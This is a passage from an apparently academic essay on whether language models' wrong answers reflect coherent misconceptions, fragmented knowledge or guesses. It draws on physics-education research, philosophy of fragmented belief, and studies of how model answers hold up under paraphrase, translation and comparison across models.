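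Models can also write as different characters. Andreas had GPT-3 continue a story about Pat, who is watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the bowling ball would land first, and the model added that this was wrong. Because a model can produce a textbook misconception without relying on it, researchers applying a human test should specify which character is supposed to answer and check whether the false claim survives when the character changes. Post-training reduces the problem by giving a chatbot one usual character, but a question phrased like a school quiz or a post on a conspiracy forum might still bring out another.

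Smolin and Wilder also question whose beliefs a test measures. They let a model reason about a case, then split the run into several continuations and asked each one for its beliefs. Models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so a belief may sometimes belong to one run and not to the model in general. An answer given after a page of reasoning doesn't measure the same thing as an answer given immediately.

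Girani stresses the third difference. People form p-prims by handling things, and even a model that takes images as input doesn't lift a weight or feel a table resist. But people often write about effort and balance, so a model could pick up an intuition from text. How much it can learn this way is uncertain. In one study that Yildirim and Paul review, the way language models related colours to one another correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with human perception. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better.

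A model's lack of a body matters most when researchers choose which questions to compare. diSessa and colleagues contrasted a string with a tube, and one leaning block with another, because those situations feel different to people. A model's answers may depend on differences that no child would care about, such as whether the question says "sphere" or "ball". The list of pupils' common wrong answers may not transfer to models either. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exams can test people with a few questions only because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. If models misunderstand it in other ways, a model could pass the exam without understanding the concept, or make an error that fits none of the categories drawn up for pupils. Any test adapted from one for pupils therefore needs open questions as well as multiple choice, and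 a category for unexpected errors.

Random variation in answers is easier to measure in models than in pupils. When four of diSessa's pupils changed their answers to an identical question, nobody could tell whether the change was random. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times, without it remembering earlier attempts, and measure how much its answers vary before changing anything.

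### Beliefs that guide action only in some contexts

Philosophers have their own way of describing people who use a belief in one context and ignore it in another. In the best-known case, David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once held three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. To get from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on.

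No single consistent map explains all of this. On the fragmented view, Lewis had several maps and used different ones in different places, so he could miss the contradiction as long as the three beliefs never came up together. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Robert Stalnaker similarly thought that people miss some of what follows from their beliefs partly because they keep those beliefs in separate states.

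Knowledge can be fragmented without being contradictory. Egan describes Lucille, who can't remember the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it's Gretl. Something similar may explain part of the dispute over children's ideas of the Earth, where open and forced-choice questions gave different results. A model may also recognise an answer it can't produce. If so, a test that uses only one format will misjudge what the model knows.

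Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, suggest describing a person with an "access table", which has one row for each kind of question and lists the information the person has available when facing it. In their example, Jack can say at once where his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives when given her name, but he can't come up with her name when given her apartment number, 23-H. The listed information can be false, so an access table could also describe a misconception that appears only in certain contexts.

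Elga and Rayo want access tables to work equally well for all the customers of a bar full of alien species, whose minds might have nothing in common. They don't claim that the rows correspond to parts of the brain, so the tables are suitable for language models too. But a table with enough rows can make any set of answers look orderly, and some philosophers complain that appealing to fragments only redescribes the behaviour it should explain. Elga and Rayo answer that the rows should be fine enough to account for as much behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

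Llama's decimal error is a difficult case by this standard. A row for the "Q:" layout ought to cover decimals in general, but Llama got three of the four new pairs right in that layout. A narrower row that covers only 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11 fits the results, but it just lists them, and if it is a fragment, it is a very small one. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the contexts before they see the answers and then predicting the model's answers to new questions.

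### Measuring whether wrong answers agree

Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice test about falling balls and gets ten questions wrong. In five, someone drops a ball while running, and in the other five, someone throws a ball horizontally off a cliff. Every question offers the same four paths, and the right one (ignoring air resistance) curves forwards and down. The model chooses path X, straight down, for all five dropped balls and path Y, straight out and then down, for all five thrown balls.

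One way to summarise these errors is pairwise agreement, *A*, the chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, are the same:

*A* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the total number of wrong answers, and *nᵢ* is the number of times the model gave the *i*th distinct wrong answer. The model gave X and Y five times each, so *A* = (5 × 4 + 5 × 4) / (10 × 9) = 40/90, or about 0.44. Sorting the pairs by type of question gives a very different result.

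| Pairs of wrong answers | Pairs | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both about carried balls | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Both about thrown balls | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One of each | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 45 | 20 | 0.44 |

If the model had been guessing among three equally likely wrong paths, *A* would be about 0.33 on average. With only ten answers, guessing gives 0.44 or more about 9% of the time, so anyone who saw only the overall score could easily take this model for a guesser. But guessing would produce such a clean split between carried and thrown balls only about once in 10,000 tries. (This assumes that the researcher chose the two types in advance. It's much easier to find a split afterwards.)

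The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. If nine of the wrong answers had been about carried balls and one about a thrown ball, the same habits would have given an *A* of 0.8. In *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish make a similar point about physics students, who often use different ideas on questions that an expert would treat as equivalent. In one study they cite, 90% of engineering students correctly compared the forces on a metal sphere moving down at constant speed on a platform, but only 54% did so for a lift going up. If an irrelevant feature makes a student switch between two ideas, the number of questions with that feature determines how often each idea appears. Bao and Redish therefore treat a student's mixture of ideas as a result of both the student and the test.

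The figure of 0.33 is also too low if some wrong options are more attractive than others. A model that guesses, but picks one wrong option 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, will have an average *A* of 0.44 without any idea behind its answers. The order of the options alone can have this effect. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which 53 people put hard science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its usual answer was wrong in nearly half of those. Shuffling the options showed that part of the models' apparent confidence came from the options' order. Shuffling is therefore a basic precaution, and asking ten different questions gives better evidence than asking one question ten times.

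Researchers who compare models face the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one large set of tests, every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. The models may share false ideas, but some wrong options may just look more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating chance agreement from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. It also requires at least 30 usable questions before it corrects for chance, three times as many as in the example.

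Even a perfect split doesn't prove that the model has two fragments, because one theory can produce both answers. Someone who thinks that throwing a ball gives it a force, but carrying it doesn't, will choose X for every carried ball and Y for every thrown one. Pairwise agreement measures how widely a model uses the same answer, which is part of what diSessa calls contextuality. It doesn't measure relational structure, so researchers also have to find out what the model does with its wrong answers.

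### Following up a wrong answer

An implication test asks the model about something that would follow if its wrong answer were true. For example, if a thrown ball flies on a force that gradually runs out by itself, a ball thrown in deep space should eventually stop. The researcher writes down what the false idea predicts, then asks each question in a fresh conversation so that the model can't simply match its last answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds that a measure of belief should also work for combinations of sentences. If it works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should work for the two joined by "and".

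*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent, so a model's false ideas should be compared with its true ones. If a model accepts only 70% of the consequences of facts it gets right, then a false idea is just as coherent if the model accepts 70% of its consequences. This test should be more informative for stronger models. Smolin and Wilder found that conflicts such as giving an event a 60% chance but refusing a bet on it at 2:1 were much less common in the most capable models.

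In a challenge test, the researcher disputes a model's answer and sees whether the model keeps it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) studied this in 12 models, using statements about where cities are, what medicines are for and what words mean. It measures a belief's stability by how well the belief persists across the model's other beliefs. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88 compared with 0.71 for medicines. Among beliefs to which a model assigned equal probability, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. How well a belief withstands challenge therefore seems to depend on its connections to other beliefs as well as on the model's confidence in it.

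But a model may abandon an answer for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. Post-training may have taught it to agree, because people often like agreement. Researchers should therefore challenge right answers just as hard as wrong ones. If the model abandons both equally often, the fact that it abandoned a wrong answer is not evidence that it was guessing.

In a correction test, researchers teach the model something and then check whether its other answers change. Suppose they explain, using carried balls as the example, that a moving ball needs no force to keep it going. If one idea about force caused both X and Y, both errors should disappear. If the model had two fragments, Y may well survive. The result is harder to interpret if a developer only trains the model to pick the right path for carried balls. Y could then survive because it was a separate fragment, or because the training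 didn't change the theory behind both answers.

The second possibility is surface compliance, in which a model gives the corrected answer where it was trained to but still uses the old idea in other contexts. Irene similarly wrote the right explanation of night under a drawing that still showed the old one. To detect surface compliance in a model, researchers need to test questions that look quite different from the ones in the correction. They also need to check that the model hasn't started choosing the curved path everywhere, including for a ball dropped by someone standing still.

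How the model is corrected also matters. Telling it the right answer in a conversation doesn't change its weights, so it will probably choose X again in a new conversation, even if it answers related questions correctly after the correction.

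## Does the same wrong answer return when the question is reworded?

The simplest way to test a wrong answer is to reword the question and see whether the model gives the same answer again. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues tested factual knowledge this way in 2021 and found that language models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased queries. A model's paraphrase consistency is the degree to which it gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question.

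Most researchers who measure whether answers stay the same across rewordings want to know how far they can rely on a right answer. They track right answers closely but often group all the wrong ones together, which makes it hard to tell a misconception from a guess.

### Errors that persist and errors that shift

*Rethinking Hallucinations* pays more attention to wrong answers than most studies do. Its central idea is prompt multiplicity. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, shows prompt multiplicity if a change to the prompt that shouldn't matter makes the model change its answer to at least one question. The overall score may stay the same while this happens. To measure how stable the answer to a single question is, the study uses self-consistency, which is like pairwise agreement but compares all the answers, right or wrong, to different versions of one question:

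*SC* = Σ *pᵢ*²

Here *pᵢ* is the share of versions that led to answer *i*. If nine of ten versions produce the same answer, *SC* is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the split is eight to two, *SC* drops to 0.68. The study counts an answer as stable when *SC* is at least 0.8, and calls a stable wrong answer a "prompt-agnostic error". It classifies every unstable answer, right or wrong, as "randomness".

The researchers tested 16 open models from six families, the newest from 2024, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They concentrated on three: TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite popular myths; Med-HALT, which has medical questions; and Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage. For TruthfulQA, they put six example questions with answers before the real question and tried 50 orders of the examples. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. They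 changed the wording only for Wiki-FACTOR, using ten automatic paraphrases.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent. Answers were far more random on Med-HALT, with Wiki-FACTOR in between. The study's accuracy figures give a minimum for the share of errors that were persistent. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 39% of TruthfulQA right on average and changed its answer at least once on 17% of the questions. It therefore gave the same answer every time on the other 83%. It can have been right every time on at most 39% of the questions, so it gave the same wrong answer in all 50 orders on at least 44%, which is at least 72% of its errors.

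| Model | Benchmark | Average accuracy | Questions on which the answer ever changed | Errors that never changed (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 33% | 22% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Med-HALT | 35% | 31% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Med-HALT | 35% | 61% | 7% |

By the same arithmetic, at least two-thirds of the TruthfulQA errors never changed for any of the 16 models. The two Llama models had almost identical scores on Med-HALT but made very different kinds of errors.

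The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the questions and options stayed the same and only the order of the preceding examples changed. The researchers also took the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, so an option could win every time just because it reads naturally. And the models had to choose one of the options, whereas Kim and colleagues found that most persistent errors give way to at least some expression of uncertainty when "I don't know" is allowed. On Wiki-FACTOR, where the wording changed, the models changed their answers to between 37% and 48% of the questions. Nobody checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of those changes may have been justified.

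Individual examples make it clearer that persistent errors are of different kinds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but her story is much less well known. This error may be a real false belief, though an isolated one. The same model consistently answered that it's a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie because the mouse will ask for a glass of milk. That is the plot of a picture book, which the model could repeat without having any false ideas about mice. On Med-HALT, it kept diagnosing a girl's rash as an atypical form of hand, foot and mouth disease, although the question referred to a photograph that the model never received.

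BLOOM-7.1B is an extreme case. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to classify as true or false, it scored 50% and changed its answer to only 0.6% of the claims across 50 prompts. It probably gave nearly every claim the same label. If so, about half of its answers were persistent errors, but none of them reflected a belief about the claim's subject.

The "randomness" category also mixes different kinds of error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave every answer from one to four when asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, which looks like guessing. It also switched between answers on whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. That could be guessing, but it could equally be fragmented knowledge, if some prompts elicit the fable and others zoology. *Rethinking Hallucinations* doesn't separate the two, because an unreliable answer does the user much the same harm in both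 cases.

A persistent error is not necessarily hard to correct. For nine of the ten paraphrases of one Wiki-FACTOR passage, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose a sentence saying that a bar owner called Tarracino retired in 1992, when the correct year was 1989. The researchers then added a search step that put passages from Wikipedia into the prompt. The model chose 1989 when the retrieved passage contained that year, but went back to 1992 when it didn't.

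Persistent errors are harder to spot. The researchers tested four common methods of detecting hallucinations, which mostly measure a model's uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, none of the four gave reliably different average scores to right and wrong answers across the 16 models, but all four distinguished stable answers from unstable ones.

### When the wording itself changes

Faghih and colleagues paraphrased much more carefully. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question, sometimes in a particular tone, such as formal or casual. They threw out paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. People who judged about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions agreed with the automatic checks 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

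The researchers then gave the questions to 13 models, from a very small Qwen3 model to GPT-4.1, using deterministic decoding. Two of the benchmarks were factual (TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of short and mostly obscure questions) and two were mathematical (GSM8K and MATH-500). Rewording usually changed the models' average scores by less than five percentage points. But on up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

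This was not visible in the averages because gains and losses cancelled out. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote across the paraphrases, although its grade changed on 23% of the questions. Stronger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but GPT-4.1's grades still conflicted in 21% of the paraphrase sets on TruthfulQA and 30% on SimpleQA.

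Models often got the original question wrong but at least one paraphrase right. In some cases, counting a question as known if any wording produced the right answer raised a model's score by about 30 percentage points. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the model had the knowledge but didn't always retrieve it. They argue that a model answering in its own words is very unlikely to guess the capital of France, because there are thousands of cities to choose from. The argument is good for questions like that one but weaker when there are only a few plausible answers, since each paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly. Where the argument holds, it suggests that the model has fragments of true knowledge.

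The study provides much less evidence about false knowledge, because its only grades for factual answers are correct, incorrect and not attempted. Like Kim and colleagues' labels, these grades don't distinguish a model that always names the same wrong city from one that names a different wrong city each time. For the mathematical questions, Faghih and colleagues also did a second analysis that counted each wrong number as a separate answer, and they found variation that the correct and incorrect grades had hidden.

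The three grades can also make a model look inconsistent when it is only unsure whether to answer. Qwen3-1.7B had conflicting grades in 47% of the SimpleQA sets but answered less than 1% of the wordings correctly on average, so most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Another experiment suggests that many of these wrong answers are guesses. Faghih and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a SimpleQA question several times before answering it. Six of the seven models gave more right answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12% and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%, while the share of questions it didn't attempt fell from 51% to 19%. The extra wrong answers are unlikely to be firm false beliefs, since the model had mostly declined to answer when it saw only the original question.

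OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in any of these rewording tests. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to get it wrong. They tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly. After a single paraphrase, GPT-5 got 5 to 10% of the questions wrong, depending on the benchmark and the version of the paraphraser. With five paraphrases of each question, it got at least one wrong for 12 to 26% of the questions, compared with 71 to 87% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

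Ordinary users would probably see fewer reversals, because Yu and colleagues rewarded the paraphraser for causing errors. The results also suggest that the stronger models of 2026 would lose fewer right answers when the wording changes. But the test starts from right answers, so it can't show whether strong models give the same wrong answer when a question is reworded.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

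There is some evidence that those remaining errors are more stable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 15 answers to each question and compared them with the model's most probable answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

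Repeated sampling helps rule out guesses, but a misconception and fragmented knowledge would both produce a consistent wrong answer to a question with the same wording. Tan and colleagues do not determine the cause, but suggest that the errors might come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases acquired in later training.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) changed the context of trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. In one new introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are preparing for a test, and the weaker one will do his best to answer. The researchers then measured how certain the model was on the questions it now got wrong, for instance by the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. In 10% to 40% of these errors, its certainty was above the level that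 best separated right answers from wrong ones.

These confident errors fell on the same questions under both introductions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions with a confident error under both introductions by the number with one under either. If each introduction led to 100 confident errors and 40 of the questions were the same, the overlap would be 40 out of 160, or 25%. When they measured certainty by the first token, the overlaps were between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for errors picked at random from the same results. But an overlap of 36% means that only about half of the confident errors under one introduction recurred under the other, assuming similar numbers of errors under each. The measure also records only which questions went wrong, so a model that gave two different wrong answers to the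 same question would still count as consistent.

The follow-up paper *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors by whether the model could give the right answer and whether it was certain of the wrong one.

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can give the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Can't give the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

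Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights answered each question six times. On the trivia set TriviaQA, they were right all six times on about two-thirds of the questions and never right on about 30%. Very few questions fell in between. When the introduction to a question changed, the models gave wrong answers to 4 to 6% of the questions they could answer, and to 7 to 14% on a harder set, Natural Questions. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

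Very slight changes to the prompt could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B could correctly identify the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Mistral-7B changed its location for the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific after a similar instruction.

These errors look much more like fragmented knowledge than misconceptions. Llama reliably produced "polar bear" in one context but not in another where it was just as relevant, as expected if its knowledge is fragmented. Firm misconceptions are also unlikely here because the researchers left out every question the model consistently got wrong. A right answer doesn't rule out a misconception, since an old idea can still slow down people who have learned the scientific explanation. But a misconception would have to affect other answers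 too, and it's hard to see what else would follow from the Arctic fox being Greenland's national animal.

Prompts that asked for accuracy caused almost as many errors as the story about Alice and Bob, which suggests that the model wasn't just playing a mediocre part. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the rates were 4.0% and 4.2% respectively. A more serious problem is that the researchers gave the models three example questions when testing their knowledge but only one when testing for errors, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the introduction.

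It is still unclear whether the false answer is also a stored fragment. It would be if Llama answered "Arctic fox" whenever the prompt called for accuracy. If the animal in its answer changed each time, Llama would have a true fragment that it sometimes fails to use, and the false answers would be guesses.

Misconceptions are more likely to appear in answers to the questions that the models never got right. Simhi and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of knowledge and call the confident errors among them uninformed guesses, although they note that some may come from memorised false information. If a model had thoroughly absorbed a popular myth, its confident errors about it would therefore be classified as guesses.

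### The same question in another language

Translation is a demanding version of the rewording test because it changes nearly every word of a question without changing the fact being tested. The text a model learns from also differs between languages, so an error that appears in all of them is less likely to depend on a particular phrase. An error that appears only in English is fragmented knowledge by definition.

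So far, this research mostly points to fragmented true knowledge. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested six models in 17 languages. Some questions covered topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of those languages. A model might fail such a question in English but answer it correctly after reasoning in Japanese. When the models first considered where a fact came from and then chose a language to reason in, their accuracy on these questions rose by 15 percentage points. Reasoning in the question's language added only 6 points, so the change of language accounted for much of the gain. The method also helped with facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, which suggests that models sometimes can't recall a fact even in a language whose texts contain it.

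*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 answers per question from each of four models, using prompts with varied wording, and translated the answers into English. It then compared how often each answer came up in different languages and found the models "systematically unstable". This kind of comparison can in principle detect a persistent error, because the same wrong city in German and Bulgarian counts as agreement. But the same right city also counts, so right and wrong answers have to be separated before the agreement can be used as evidence about false beliefs.

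Other researchers deliberately exclude errors that recur across languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines consistency as the share of claims that a model judges correctly in English and still judges correctly in another language. The paper uses this definition because a simple agreement score would reward a model for being wrong in both languages. This suits fact-checking, where the aim is to give speakers of every language equally good answers, but it leaves out the repeated errors that could reveal misconceptions.

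*SWORD* (2026) tests this more directly because most of its test items are false. It takes 500 facts from the database Wikidata, adds four distorted versions of each, and presents all 2,500 statements in eight languages. Models judge each statement true or false, and their ability to reject the false ones varies between languages. If a model accepted the same distortion in all eight, its error wouldn't depend on the wording. But the error could still come from a general tendency to answer "true", so researchers would need to check that the model rejects other distortions of the same fact.

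### Errors that different models share

Different models sometimes give the same wrong answer to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study describes these errors as "shared misconceptions". At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84%, compared with 91% for the best single model.

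Other studies find far less overlap. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In the follow-up by Simhi and colleagues, the overlap between two models' errors on questions that both could answer was just 9 to 16%.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. The Colombian figure covers only models that got a question wrong, and those models chose from a short list of options. Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right, and their models answered in their own words. So two models may seldom fail on the same question but still choose the same wrong option when they do.

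Some of the similarity comes from shared origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with about 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different developers. Strong models may converge on the same false ideas, but the questions they still get wrong may also have unusually tempting options or mistakes in the official answers.

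The best evidence that models can agree without sharing a false belief comes from questions that have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. One question asks which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which isn't a real term in physics. Other models then answered the questions without being told which option was marked, and with the options in a new order. They chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a second version, the first model wrote a paragraph about its made-up concept before writing the question. The other models never saw the paragraph, but they chose the marked option 86% of the time.

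Some of this agreement comes from clues in the options. In the second version, the marked option was often the longest. Zhou and colleagues guessed the answers to 340 of the questions and got 35% right in the first version and 55% in the second, so people can pick up some of the clues too. But always choosing the longest option would score lower than the models did, and the models also gave similar answers when they saw no options. *Shared Imagination* reports that questions became easier for other models when the first model wrote several in a row, perhaps because its later inventions were more typical of what any model would produce.

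The models can't all have been trained on the same false account of the Peterson interaction, because there isn't one. More likely, they have learned similar patterns about which words go together in a physics question, and these patterns lead them to the same guess. The same could happen with real questions. Fifteen models that have learned nothing about a particular Colombian statute might all choose the option that sounds most like a law.

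A shared error shows that the models aren't choosing at random, but it concerns only one question. If a model has a coherent misconception that a certain kind of contract is valid without a signature, it should also say that someone who breaks such an unsigned contract owes compensation. Counting how many other models make the first mistake can't tell us whether any of them would make the second.

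## Do a model's wrong answers fit together?

Suppose someone thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. Their haikus will all be wrong in the same way because they follow the same false rule. This example, from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrates a coherent misconception.

A model could contradict itself about haikus in two ways. It might define a haiku correctly but write five-eight-five syllables every time. Its wrong answers would agree with each other, so it could have a misconception alongside a memorised definition. Or it might write five-eight-five in one conversation and six-seven-five in the next, in which case no single false rule would explain its errors. Only contradictions among the wrong answers count against a misconception. Most experiments measure contradictions between right and wrong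 answers, so they are weaker evidence about misconceptions than they seem.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding* tests whether models can use the concepts they can define. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to decide whether something was an example of it, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

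The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong and failed about 40% of the other tasks. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that 1 means random guessing. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

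The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, and argue that no human would give such a combination of answers. That claim is too strong, since Irene wrote the right explanation of night under a drawing that contradicted it. The researchers also acknowledge that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until they have applied it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter exam, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before it got credit for understanding. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get the next ten questions right.

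The tasks may be so hard that people would fail them too. To address this objection, the paper gives examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but giving people the same tasks would have been more convincing.

A model that can define a concept but misuses it may or may not misuse it consistently. To find out, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether that output was an example of the concept. Across nine models, the second answer contradicted the first about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and only 2% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that models have conflicting notions of the same concept, not just consistent but wrong ones.

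But this test can't detect a clash between two wrong answers. A poem either is a haiku or isn't, so when a model writes a poem as a haiku and then denies that it is one, one of the two responses must be right. GPT-4o may have broken the rule while writing and applied it correctly while checking. DeepSeek-R1's result is harder to explain that way, because it misused concepts about as often as the other models but almost always gave consistent answers, as it would if it had consistent false ideas. It could also have produced good examples when there were no constraints to meet, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

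A more general test has a model answer an exam question, write five related questions, answer those and then grade its own answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The paper treats this as a minimum rate of misunderstanding, because a model may also overlook its own mistakes. That minimum may be too high, because the model also had to write some deliberately wrong answers. If one of them turned out to be right, accurately marking it as correct would count as a failure.

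### ChatGPT's answers about force

Physics allows a closer comparison with students, because teachers have tests in which the wrong options are common mistakes. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which has 30 multiple-choice questions. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave it to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, with the pictures described in words. ChatGPT got 18 right, about as many as a student who has just grasped the basics.

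Kortemeyer linked several of the 12 errors to the idea of impetus. In three of them, an object immediately moved in the direction of a new force, regardless of its earlier motion. In another, the object returned to its original motion once the force stopped.

Kortemeyer lists all 30 of ChatGPT's answers, so we can check whether one theory explains them. *A three-year comparative study of dominant misconceptions among first-year physics students* (Chrysostomou, Cornell and Naylor, 2023) has a key matching most of the wrong options to a false idea. If ChatGPT had relied on one of these ideas throughout, it should have chosen the matching option nearly every time one was offered.

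| False idea | Questions with a matching option | ChatGPT chose it | ChatGPT made another error | ChatGPT was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impetus, in any form | 16 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| The last force to act determines the motion | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The heavier or more active object exerts more force | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacles exert no force | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

ChatGPT didn't have a general impetus theory. It chose the familiar misconception for a ball thrown straight up, an upward force that fades as the ball rises, but for a tennis ball in flight it rejected every option that included a force left over from the hit. It still got the tennis question right after Kortemeyer changed the scenario and reordered the options.

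Two of ChatGPT's errors are inconsistent with each other. Four questions are about how hard two objects push on each other, and ChatGPT got two of them right. In the third it chose an option in which an obstacle exerts no force, and in the fourth an option in which the heavier or more active object pushes harder. Someone who always thought that the heavier or more active object pushes harder would have got all four wrong, and someone who always thought that obstacles exert no force would have got three wrong, because the fourth question has no option that matches this idea.

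ChatGPT was much more consistent in applying the idea that the last force determines the motion. It chose this idea in three of four questions and got none of the four right. Kortemeyer counts these errors as impetus errors, but someone with an impetus theory would expect the object to keep some of its earlier motion. ChatGPT may have had a narrower false rule, in which a new force replaces the old motion. In the fourth question, where the force stops, it answered that the object would return to its old path instead of continuing in the new direction. Four questions are too few to tell whether this was a small misconception or a fragment of knowledge.

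The letters alone can't always show why an answer was wrong. In a question about two moving blocks, ChatGPT worked out that block A was slower than block B at first and faster later, but concluded that they never had the same speed. The key attributes that option to confusing velocity with acceleration. ChatGPT's working shows no such confusion, only a failure to notice that A must have matched B's speed at some point in between. Kortemeyer also generally used the first answer to each question, so some of the errors might not have recurred on a second try.

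### Do models make the same mistakes as students?

Chrysostomou and colleagues also list the most common wrong answers of about 800 first-year students in Johannesburg. Six of ChatGPT's 12 errors match the most common wrong answer among both men and women, and one more matches only the women's. Choosing at random among the four wrong options on each question would give three matches on average, and six or more about 5% of the time. ChatGPT's errors therefore look somewhat like the students', even though they don't follow from one theory.

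Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found the same tendency on a much larger scale. They gave Llama and Qwen models 3,202 questions from six school subjects, each with three wrong options. When the models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The rate was about 51% even for a model with half a billion weights.

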